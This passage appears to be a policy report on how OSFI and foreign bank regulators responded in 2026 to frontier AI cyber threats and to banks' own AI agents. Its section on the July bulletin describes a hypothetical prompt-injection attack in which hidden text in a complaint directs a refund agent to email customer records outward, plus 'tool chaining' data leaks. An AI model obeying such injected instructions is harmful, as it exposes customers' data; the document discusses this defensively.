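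The comparison is weaker on how trouble spreads. In 2008 banks had lent to each other, so one bank's losses threatened its lenders. Frightened lenders then withheld money from healthy banks too, and forced sales pushed down asset prices for everyone. A bank that loses an AI tool does not owe anybody more money. It can go back to older software, assign more staff to monitoring or switch to another supplier, which is inconvenient but much easier than replacing billions of dollars of funding overnight. The danger would grow if banks dismissed the staff who could do the work without AI, or if attackers struck during the outage.

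The suspension was a poor test of either view. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, so hardly any bank could have come to depend on it.

AI investment could also cause a crisis more like that of 2008. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, warned about concentrated and intertwined AI investments as well as models' growing skill at exploiting flaws. The Canadian banks' direct lending to the AI industry looks modest so far. RBC put its exposure at less than 1.5% of its loans and acceptances, and TD put its own at 1% of gross loans. Scotiabank has lent about $3.6 billion to data centres, roughly a third of its technology loans. These figures exclude indirect losses, such as those on loans to other borrowers who couldn't repay after a fall in share prices.

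Thomson told analysts that Canada's "concentrated" banking sector was well placed to deal with cyber threats, because a few large banks have ample resources and often talk to each other about security. Such close contact plausibly helps the banks share warnings, but it could also lead them to choose the same suppliers.

Carney's remedy was to "build out and diversify". Hemmadi (2026), in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*, reported that Carney meant this to cover AI tools for security and critical systems. A second American supplier would help a Canadian bank if Anthropic had a technical failure, but the U.S. government could restrict both companies at once. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) described the danger as reliance on a few American providers. An open-weight model running on the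 bank's own computers would keep working after an export ban. Such models are still some months behind the best closed ones in cyber security, so a bank might keep one in reserve and use a stronger model day to day.

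## OSFI's later steps, from voluntary practices to a proposed safety code

OSFI's Annual Risk Outlook (2026) is dated 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos and 15 days before the email. It put three risks at the top: mortgage lending, banks' ties to less regulated firms such as hedge funds and private lenders, and banks' ability to raise cash under stress. AI came under a fourth heading, "Other risks", along with cyber security, outside suppliers and several more.

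Mortgages were a more immediate worry. About 3.1 million, or 52% of the total, were due to renew by the end of 2027. Of these, 1.3 million would be renewing for the first time since the low interest rates of 2021 and 2022, and OSFI expected those borrowers' payments to rise materially.

OSFI had recognized the danger despite the lower ranking. In the same outlook, it wrote that attackers' AI tools were increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats, and it expected flaws in widely used software to remain "the most persistent and high-impact technology risk". The email two weeks later made a stronger claim about time and named a model, but OSFI already held most of the views behind it.

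OSFI had given AI more prominence in its fall 2024 update, naming it as one of two risks that had intensified since the spring. A year later, OSFI stressed tariffs and the housing market in its fall update.

The April outlook also listed what supervisors would do in the year to 1 April 2027. They would run "intelligence-led" tests of banks' cyber defences, in which testers copy real attackers' methods, and carry out targeted reviews of cyber and technology risk. They would also check whether institutions were ready for the parts of Guideline E-21 that took effect on 1 September. This work may affect a bank that is slow to patch more than any bulletin, because a supervisor who finds late patches in a review can tell the bank that it falls short of B-13.

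### The July bulletin on banks' own AI

The April bulletin is about outsiders who attack banks with frontier AI, while the one OSFI posted on 13 July, as Reuters was preparing its story, is mainly about AI that banks use themselves. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. OSFI warned that agents can amplify the risks of generative AI. For example, if a generative system misreads a customer's contract, an employee may notice the error in its summary, but an agent might act on the same mistake and close the account.

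Suppose a bank has an AI agent that handles complaints about card charges by reading the customer's message, looking up the account and refunding small amounts. A fraudster sends a complaint with hidden text telling the agent to email a hundred other customers' records to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because a language model may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

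OSFI's suggested limits on permissions would block the theft at several points. If the agent can open only the account named in the complaint, it can't read the other records. If it can use only approved tools, and those exclude outside email, it can't send anything to the fraudster. The bank can also give the agent a login that expires when the task ends, so a stolen copy soon stops working, and require an employee to approve any large refund.

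Giving each agent its own identity lets the bank trace afterwards what the agent did, and disable it without affecting anyone else. If the complaints agent uses an employee's login, the bank's records show that the employee opened the files, and investigators can't tell whether the employee or the agent did. They also can't shut off the agent without locking out the employee.

OSFI also warned about "tool chaining", which resembles the chaining of software flaws. For example, an agent might have permission to read a record, copy text into a document and share documents with a supplier. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let customer data leave the bank. A manager who approves permissions one at a time could easily miss this risk.

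The advice on AI-written code relates more closely to the April email. OSFI warned that generative AI can reproduce insecure patterns from its training data, and that an agent could on its own put defective code into live systems. It suggested checking the code for vulnerabilities before it goes live. The amount of code is also a problem. For example, a bank's programmers might write 10,000 lines a week containing two serious flaws, and reviewers might have time to read all of it. If AI tripled the output at the same error rate, there would be six flaws a week, about four of them in code that nobody had time to review. Banks would then be adding flaws to their software while attackers were getting better at finding them.

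The same part of the bulletin covers changes to the AI itself. A supplier's update to a model, or an employee's edit to its instructions, can alter how it behaves even if the bank's other software stays the same. OSFI suggested treating models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets, which means staff would record, test and approve changes to them as they do for a payments program.

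OSFI advised banks to test what happens when an AI service goes down and to prepare manual fallbacks. For example, if AI sorts 5,000 fraud alerts a day and staff can review only 800, the bank has to decide beforehand which 800 they will read, perhaps those involving the largest payments. OSFI also suggested that banks assess how easily they could switch suppliers and require suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had just shown that a service can stop abruptly.

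Both bulletins cover defence. In July OSFI listed AI-generated exploits among the threats and suggested using AI, "including advanced frontier models", to rank risks and speed up patching. That advice was more practical than it would have been in April, because Fable 5 had become publicly available again on 1 July.

The July bulletin names no model, and its wording is slightly softer than that of the April one. In April OSFI wrote "we expect" when it discussed governance, but in July it wrote that institutions "can assess" their governance and "can consider" the measures, and referred them to its guidelines for expectations. The change is a little surprising, because a bank has far more control over its own agents than over criminals, so OSFI could more reasonably demand results.

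### The October outlook and the proposed code

In OSFI's fall update, the Semi-Annual Risk Outlook of 8 October, AI moved from "Other risks" to the centre. The outlook covers how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). One flaw can involve all four if an attacker uses AI to exploit it, the bank's hurried fix causes an outage, a supplier with the same flaw shuts down its service, and customers lose confidence in the bank.

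OSFI told institutions to strengthen governance, controls and testing as AI advances, much as it had advised in April. The Canadian Press did not report any new deadline or inspection, so the tests and reviews in the April outlook remain the clearest supervisory plans. OSFI's head, Superintendent Peter Routledge, said resilience had become a competitive advantage.

The day before, Routledge had gone further, telling a conference of the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body, that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that OSFI had mostly left banks' use of AI alone until then and was now considering minimum standards for it. Routledge attributed the change to rapid advances in AI. He pointed to Mythos and other frontier models, which people could use for cyberattacks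 or other illicit activity, and to agents that operate with little human oversight, telling reporters, "That's frightening."

Routledge's other reason was that some Canadian banks were further ahead than others in preparing for AI risks, though he thought they were generally prepared. He wanted a "minimum level of safety or resilience" across the system, so that weaknesses at one institution would be less likely to spread to those it deals with.

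In October, OSFI had no draft of the code and no approved timeline, though Routledge said a consultation could begin as early as spring. The code's scope is also unclear. Minimum standards for how banks use AI would address the subject of the July bulletin. They would do little about the problem raised in the April email, that attackers with AI leave banks less time to patch, because even banks that don't use AI face it. Routledge gave both attackers' models and banks' agents as reasons for the code, so OSFI may intend to cover both.

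Routledge said the code would go beyond OSFI's earlier advisory reports and would probably build on two other projects. One is the Financial Industry Forum on AI, a series of workshops that OSFI runs with the Global Risk Institute and other public bodies. More than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities, consumer groups and government took part in the second round, according to Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks*. The final report, OSFI's *FIFAI II*, came out in March with a notice that it should not be read as guidance from OSFI or any other authority, so turning its ideas into minimum standards would change their status.

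The second project is OSFI's work with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. A week after Routledge spoke, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported that the board had set out a framework to help financial institutions strengthen their AI governance. OSFI could borrow from the framework, and banks that operate in several countries would then not have to meet a separate Canadian list.

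### Routledge's later remarks

Routledge returned to AI on 27 October at a technology festival in Toronto. OSFI's *Media advisory* (2026) for the event announced a discussion of AI's opportunities, the risks it changes and how sound risk management can support innovation. It did not mention the safety code, and no available account reports what he said.

On 2 November he took a different tone on risk more broadly, saying that OSFI may have gone too far in protecting the financial system and was raising its tolerance for risk to encourage competition. *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure* (McIntyre, 2026) reports him saying that "the system is tough enough to take a punch" and that regulation focused only on stability would lead the industry to stop innovating.

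OSFI had already begun to loosen some of its other rules. In June it lowered the domestic stability buffer, a cushion of capital that the largest banks must hold, from 3.5% to 3% of their risk-weighted assets. In September Routledge said OSFI would consider letting smaller lenders hold less capital and lowering the barriers that keep new lenders out of the market.

New minimum standards on AI can be compatible with accepting more bank failures, though the two policies seem to conflict. When a small lender fails because a competitor offered better loans, its customers move elsewhere and the other banks carry on. An attack through software that banks share can hit many of them in the same week, including the ones those customers would have moved to. A regulator could therefore accept more failures caused by competition and still want a firm limit on failures caused by such attacks.

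The conflict is sharper over costs. Suppose that meeting the code cost any bank at least $5 million a year for specialists and testing. That minimum would be 0.05% of annual expenses at a bank that spends $10 billion, but 5% at a newcomer that spends $100 million. A uniform code could discourage the entrants Routledge wants to attract, unless OSFI scaled its demands to a firm's size and connections. OSFI's *Media advisory* (2026) of 4 December says Routledge will discuss competition, innovation and OSFI's evolving approach to risk in a speech on 8 December, but it doesn't mention AI.

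### Where Guideline E-23 fits

OSFI has already set expectations for AI in Guideline E-23, which comes into force on 1 May 2027. The guideline deals with model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model it relies on is wrong or because staff misuse it. According to BLG's *OSFI responds to the growing use of AI*, it applies to all federally regulated institutions and to all their models, whatever the purpose or level of risk. It also applies to models that outside suppliers develop.

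A bank has to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each and manage it from design to retirement. For a model that helps decide mortgage applications, staff would record why the bank needs it and where its data comes from. Independent reviewers would check that it works as intended before the bank starts using it. The bank would then monitor its results and warn the people who depend on it when it is retired. E-23 ties the amount of scrutiny to the risk, so a model that suggests opening hours for a branch would need much less.

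Friesen (2026) wrote in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that banks would have to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions and had less than a year to prepare. This is hardest with rented models, whose inner workings the bank can't examine. BLG warns that many AI suppliers may not yet offer the validation and reporting that E-23 calls for, and suggests that banks address this through close oversight and contract terms.

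Rented models also change quickly. Anthropic released the second version of Fable 84 days after the first, and the third 69 days after that. A bank that took 90 days to review each version would have finished reviewing the first two only after their replacements came out. It could keep using the version it had reviewed for as long as the supplier offered it, or find a quicker way to review small changes. Neither choice is ideal if the newer version is also better at finding the bank's own flaws.

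E-23 concerns models that a bank uses, so it leaves out the main subject of the April email:

| Problem | Does E-23 deal with it? | What else OSFI has |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI turns down sound mortgage applicants | Yes | The July bulletin's advice on checking AI outputs |
| An agent with too many permissions leaks customer records | Partly. The bank must assess and monitor the model, but access rights belong mainly to B-13 | The July bulletin's advice on agents |
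| A supplier's AI service stops working | Partly. The bank must manage the risks of outside models, but not necessarily have a replacement | B-10, E-21 and the July bulletin's advice on fallbacks |
| A criminal uses AI to exploit a flaw that the bank hasn't patched | No | B-13 and the April bulletin |

In the last case, the model belongs to the criminal, so the bank can't inventory or test it. If the safety code covered only banks' own AI, it would leave this gap and overlap heavily with E-23.

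### Voluntary practices or minimum standards

The best argument for voluntary bulletins is that OSFI can issue them quickly. OSFI sent its email three weeks after the Mythos announcement and posted the second bulletin 11 weeks later. OSFI could add advice about agents without revising a guideline. A detailed rule written in April might have assumed that only a few selected organisations had such models, which was no longer true by July.

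Bulletins also allow for differences between institutions. A bank with modern systems can automate its tests and patch every week, while one with a 30-year-old payments program might do better to isolate the program first and then patch it carefully. A single deadline for both could cause an outage at the second bank.

OSFI can also act without new standards. B-13 already covers patching, access and monitoring, and OSFI can press a bank that falls short. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, makes a similar argument for the United States, where recent federal guidance did not set rules for banks' use of AI but examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Caution also has risks. When the Global Risk Institute and its partners brought together more than 50 senior people in October 2025 to discuss AI and financial stability,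 several said that the greatest long-term risk might be failing to innovate quickly enough.

However, general expectations are hard to enforce. B-13 sets no fixed deadline for patching. If a bank takes 40 days and says its old systems allowed nothing faster, a supervisor has to argue about what was possible at that bank. A fixed deadline would let the supervisor check compliance from the dates alone.

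Uneven preparation makes this more important, because advice tends to help the institutions that were already paying attention. If nine of ten banks patch an urgent flaw in 5 days and the tenth takes 40, the average is 8.5 days. If the nine respond to a bulletin by cutting their time to 4 days and the tenth ignores it, the average falls to 7.6 days, but an attacker still has 40 days at the weakest bank. A 14-day limit would instead cut the tenth bank's time to 14 days and the average to 5.9, without any change at the other nine.

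The tenth bank's delay could harm other banks, because an attacker who controls its systems could send them false payment instructions or stop payments they are counting on. Participants in the Global Risk Institute workshop also agreed that AI could worsen operational fragility. The tenth bank pays the whole cost of patching faster, but part of the benefit goes to others, so it may reasonably spend less than would be best for the system. This is the weakness in Routledge's remark about competitive advantage. Banks need a minimum standard because resilience does not completely pay for itself.

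Minimum standards also have drawbacks. Some of the nine faster banks might slow down once they knew that 14 days was acceptable, and their compliance staff might spend time documenting that they met the limit instead of working on repairs. A limit that is strict in 2027 may be lax a year later. If the weakness is in a supplier's software, a rule for banks can affect the repair only through their contracts with the supplier.

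A short code seems better than a long one. OSFI has a good case for minimum standards where a failure can harm other institutions and a supervisor can easily check compliance. These could include a deadline for fixing flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting on internet-facing systems, or a separate identity for every agent that can move money. OSFI has a weaker case for turning advice such as "strengthen senior management literacy" into a rule, since a bank could comply by running one short course. That advice fits better in bulletins, as does anything likely to be out of date within a year.

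OSFI would need qualified staff to enforce even a short code. According to Chouiekh, Routledge told reporters that OSFI had enough staff overall but needed more specialists, and would prioritize hiring experts in AI and digital technology. Federal agencies are under pressure to limit their headcount, so OSFI may have to replace departing generalists with specialists. It will compete with banks and technology companies for them. OSFI can get some expertise from outside, as it did when it invited the head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to brief institutions on AI threats at an industry day. But its own supervisors would have to judge whether a particular bank's agent had too much access.

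E-21 is a rough guide to how long a code might take. OSFI published the final text about ten months after the consultation began, then gave institutions about two years to comply fully. If it opened a three-month consultation on the code in April 2027 and kept the same pace, it would publish the code around February 2028 and give banks until early 2030 to comply fully. OSFI could move faster with a shorter document. But if open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, criminals could download a rough equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra before the consultation closed.

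## How other countries' regulators responded to Mythos

Authorities in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and the euro area also warned their banks about AI-assisted attacks between April and July 2026. Their technical advice was much like OSFI's. They differed more in how publicly they gave it and in what they required banks to do afterwards.

### The United States

The American authorities responded first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

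The bankers were already in town for an industry group's board meeting. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo met Powell and Bessent, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. Dimon probably needed the warning least, since JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

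Most of the details come from unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a written instruction or a deadline.

Later that spring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave some written advice in a risk report. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), the OCC wrote that banks would be better placed against AI-enabled attacks if they patched promptly, used multi-factor authentication and adopted AI tools for defence. The statement did not require banks to take these steps.

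OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, replaced guidance from 2011 on the models that banks themselves use. It was not a response to Mythos, and the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of its scope because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Like Canada's Guideline E-23, this guidance concerns the models a bank relies on for its own decisions, while cyber guidance deals with intruders, whatever tools they use. Leaving generative AI out of this guidance therefore did not weaken banks' existing cyber security duties, and covering it would not have helped a bank against a criminal with Mythos.

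The exclusion does matter for banks' own AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argued that examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents, although the agencies had not told banks what a good answer is. The gap may be temporary, because the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Canada's E-23, by contrast, will cover all of a bank's models. The American guidance is also weaker than an OSFI guideline for the models it does cover, because the agencies promised that banks would face no supervisory criticism for not following it.

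### Australia

The closest parallel to OSFI's email came a day later, on 30 April, when the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) published a letter on AI to every institution it regulates. APRA (2026) wrote an attachment for chief risk, technology and information security officers, the same three kinds of executive that OSFI had emailed. The letter covers AI in general, but APRA also warned of cyber threats from "high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos".

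Unlike OSFI, APRA could tell institutions what it had found in its late-2025 review of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. The institutions' patching timelines did not consistently keep up with the faster threats. AI-written code was straining their controls on software changes. Some institutions depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier.

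APRA also used firmer language. It wrote that it "expects" institutions to patch promptly, test AI-generated code and keep a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. It said it would take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement against institutions that failed to manage AI risks adequately for their size and complexity. It did not say how many days a patch could take, so a dispute over a late patch would depend on what counts as "timely", much as it would under OSFI's B-13.

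On 8 May the markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), called on the firms it licenses to urgently strengthen their cyber defences. In June and July APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including suppliers that neither agency regulates. APRA was encouraged that better-prepared firms shared practical lessons with others, and it published a checklist for boards. The roundtables could help with the uneven preparation that worried OSFI's head, Peter Routledge, in October, although firms that ignore a regulator's letters may not take part in its meetings either.

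### The United Kingdom

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury published a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the text on the FCA's website, they named no product but wrote that current frontier models can already achieve more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner could, faster and at lower cost.

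They wanted firms to rank and repair flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", while limiting the risk that the repairs cause problems. They also wanted firms to prepare for large numbers of flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software, consider the dangers of outdated systems when deciding what to spend money on, and consider whether they had appropriate insurance.

The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, but they also wrote that firms "need to take action" in line with existing rules on operational resilience. Like OSFI's bulletin, the statement therefore adds no duty, but a bank that ignores it may breach rules that already apply.

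Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, defended this approach on 7 July. "It's not about issuing edicts," he said, according to Canepa of Reuters. Bailey wanted banks and authorities to share what they knew about flaws in the financial system. A bank may well speak more freely in such a meeting than in a plan that its supervisor will later use to judge it. But outsiders can't tell whether the meetings lead to faster repairs.

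Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly, an authority OSFI does not have over Anthropic. It had just designated four American cloud companies as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under the oversight of financial regulators. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, a government-appointed adviser on AI in finance, said the government could do the same with AI companies.

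### The euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, took longest to write to them. *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic’s new AI model* (Canepa, 2026) reported that its supervisors were preparing questions about Mythos by mid-April. The supervisors held an event for banks on 26 May. On 7 July, ten weeks after OSFI's email, the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, sent bank chief executives a public letter with a deadline.

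In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and the timetable. Banks were to concentrate first on patching, detecting intruders and checking suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and replace old technology later. Buch also told them to fix without delay any relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found.

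To free up staff for this, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections. Supervisors would wait longer for some information, but the people who answer such questionnaires are often needed for urgent repairs. The British and Australian authorities offered no comparable relief in their documents.

The letter is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that legally binds banks. Buch mentioned no penalty for a late or poor plan and let banks choose their own patching targets. But the ECB planned to monitor each bank's progress and compare the plans. For example, if a bank promised to fix serious flaws in its internet-facing systems within seven days, its supervisors could later check whether it had. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *ECB requires significant institutions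 to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* calls the letter the most direct response in European banking supervision so far.

The ESRB released its own warning on the same day, though it is dated 25 June. It described how attacks could set off runs on banks, or even countries, that people thought less secure. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets supported the warning and were working with national regulators to clarify what they expect of firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

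### How OSFI's response compares

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Form | Named Mythos? | What banks were asked to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | 7 April | Private meeting | Yes, according to people familiar with it | Take precautions | No known requirement |
| OSFI, Canada | 29 April | Email to executives, and a bulletin | Yes | Consider faster patching, stronger defences and recovery tests | No, but existing guidelines apply |
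| APRA, Australia | 30 April | Public letter | Yes | Patch promptly, test security and manage AI suppliers | Sets expectations, with a threat of enforcement |
| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury, UK | 15 May | Public statement | No | Repair flaws faster and at scale, and prepare to recover | No new expectations, but existing rules apply |
| ECB, euro area | 7 July | Public letter | No | Submit an action plan by 31 October | Sets a deadline, and relies on a binding EU regulation |

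OSFI was among the quickest to write to banks, but it asked less of them than APRA or the ECB did. APRA's letter is the best evidence that OSFI could have been firmer without taking longer. Both regulators are responsible for banks' soundness, relied on existing standards, and wrote within a day of each other. APRA also published its letter immediately, which suggests that a general warning like this did not have to stay private.

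The ECB's deadline for banks to deliver their plans fell almost seven months after the Mythos announcement, and repairs could take longer still. By the deadline, criminals may have been able to download a rough open-weight equivalent of the model. A bank that acted on OSFI's optional advice in May would have been better protected than one that waited until October to finish an excellent plan.

None of the five set a maximum number of days for installing a patch. They also drew on shared technical advice. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that in June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to patch faster, deal with old systems and limit unnecessary access. Buch's reading list includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance and the British joint statement.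 It omits OSFI's April bulletin, but it also omits APRA's letter, which was certainly public, so the omission is weak evidence of when OSFI posted the bulletin.

Public documents don't fully show how hard supervisors press banks. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that six sources told Reuters in October that American and European regulators were questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. American supervisors were evidently asking detailed questions even though Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, had called in July for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" on lower-risk uses of AI.

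### Whether naming Mythos was unusual

Among regulators responding to Mythos, OSFI was less unusual in naming a product than The Next Web suggested in July. APRA named the model a day after OSFI did, in a public letter, and referred to Anthropic's models again in its media release. Like OSFI, APRA named a product while remaining neutral, describing its framework in the letter as "technology and vendor agnostic".

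At the April meetings in Washington, ECB president Christine Lagarde cited "Anthropic and Mythos" as an example of a responsible company whose technology could do harm in the wrong hands, The Irish Times reported. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, discussed the model in the ECB's newsletter in May. Buch, however, avoided naming Mythos in the July letter and wrote that the threat was not "tied to any single tool".

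The Next Web's claim is better supported for formal documents. OSFI and APRA named Mythos in theirs, while the British authorities and the ECB did not. Timing may explain the difference. OSFI and APRA named it in April, when no other model seemed to match it. By the time the British and European documents came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched it, and OSFI's own July bulletin named no model either. Four documents are too few to be sure of this, and they provide no evidence of what regulators did about earlier technologies, which the claim also covers.

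### Which foreign banks could use Mythos

On 16 April an Anthropic executive said the company would release Mythos to UK financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In July Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and another government adviser on AI, told Reuters that very few banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK operations of American lenders. The head of one of the country's largest banks said big British lenders had no timeline for getting access, according to Seers.

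Euro-area banks seem to have had no access in this period. A source told S&P Global (2026) that they lacked it on 8 May, and Reuters still described them as excluded on 7 July. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, had argued in April that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). By then, American banks were using Mythos to find flaws, and by mid-May they were rushing to fix scores of them.

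Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Elderson told euro-area banks their lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction" and made acting more important. His advice is right about patching but helps less with undiscovered flaws in software that a bank wrote itself. Some banks sought help indirectly. ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, told S&P Global that it was working with suppliers in Project Glasswing to put temporary protections in place.

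OpenAI also filled part of the gap with its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC received it, and Santander and NatWest had it through existing agreements, according to Quinn. OpenAI also offered it to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada. The two companies' models had similar test results, so a bank with GPT-5.5 Cyber had probably lost little by waiting for Mythos.

By December both groups were, in principle, better placed to get Mythos. Anthropic said in July that it had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States, and since October security professionals have been able to apply through its expanded verification programme. No public account since July shows whether the big British or euro-area banks have Mythos. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026),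 but this is ordinary office work and doesn't show that the bank has the restricted model. Any bank can use the public version, Fable 5.2.

Rees drew much the same lesson from the delay as Mark Carney had from the June suspension, and urged Britain to build its own AI. She also suggested closer relations with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Banks that followed that suggestion might face difficult questions from supervisors, who were asking about Chinese-built models by October.

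### Whether regulators can judge such models themselves

On 28 April, the day before OSFI's email, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey suggesting that financial authorities were well behind the firms they oversee in using AI. It covers 628 organisations: 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI suppliers and 130 central banks and other authorities. The centre worked with partners including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements.

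The survey's main measure was "advanced" adoption, meaning that an organisation is extending AI across its work or already considers it transformational. About 40% of firms met this definition, compared with 20% of authorities. Similarly, 52% of firms were at least testing agentic AI, compared with 28% of authorities. About a quarter of authorities used no foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include Claude.

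Part of the gap comes from young technology firms. Among traditional institutions, which include most banks, 30% reported advanced adoption. National income also matters, with 33% of authorities in rich countries reporting advanced adoption, compared with 10% in poorer ones. The organisations volunteered to take part and rated themselves, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Only two of the authorities operated in North America, which makes the survey a poor guide to OSFI. The survey also ran from October 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

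An authority's own use of AI is an imperfect measure of whether it can judge a model like Mythos. A regulator might use AI to sort customer complaints and still have nobody who can tell whether a model's exploit works. The survey's figures on cyber security are more relevant. Of the 106 authorities that answered, 20 were testing or using AI to oversee cyber risk and operational resilience, and only three of those had fully deployed it. Few authorities therefore had much practical experience to draw on when Mythos arrived.

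Regulators can cite the AI Security Institute's results, as OSFI did, so they don't all need to test models themselves. But the institute could not tell OSFI how long a particular Canadian bank takes to patch its payments system or how many banks rely on the same AI supplier. Supervisors have to collect that information from the banks.

Only 24% of authorities collected data on how firms use AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). If eight of a country's ten largest banks used one company's model to detect intruders, and the company withdrew it overnight, as Anthropic did with two models in June, a supervisor without this data would have to call all ten banks to learn which had lost part of their defences.

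The ECB was better prepared. Buch (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in June that it had already collected information on banks' AI strategies and uses. It should learn more about their defences from the October action plans. The Cambridge researchers recommend that regulators adopt agentic AI themselves to keep up with the industry. Agentic AI may help authorities read a hundred action plans, but an authority that has not asked banks how long they take to patch their systems would gain more from asking them that.
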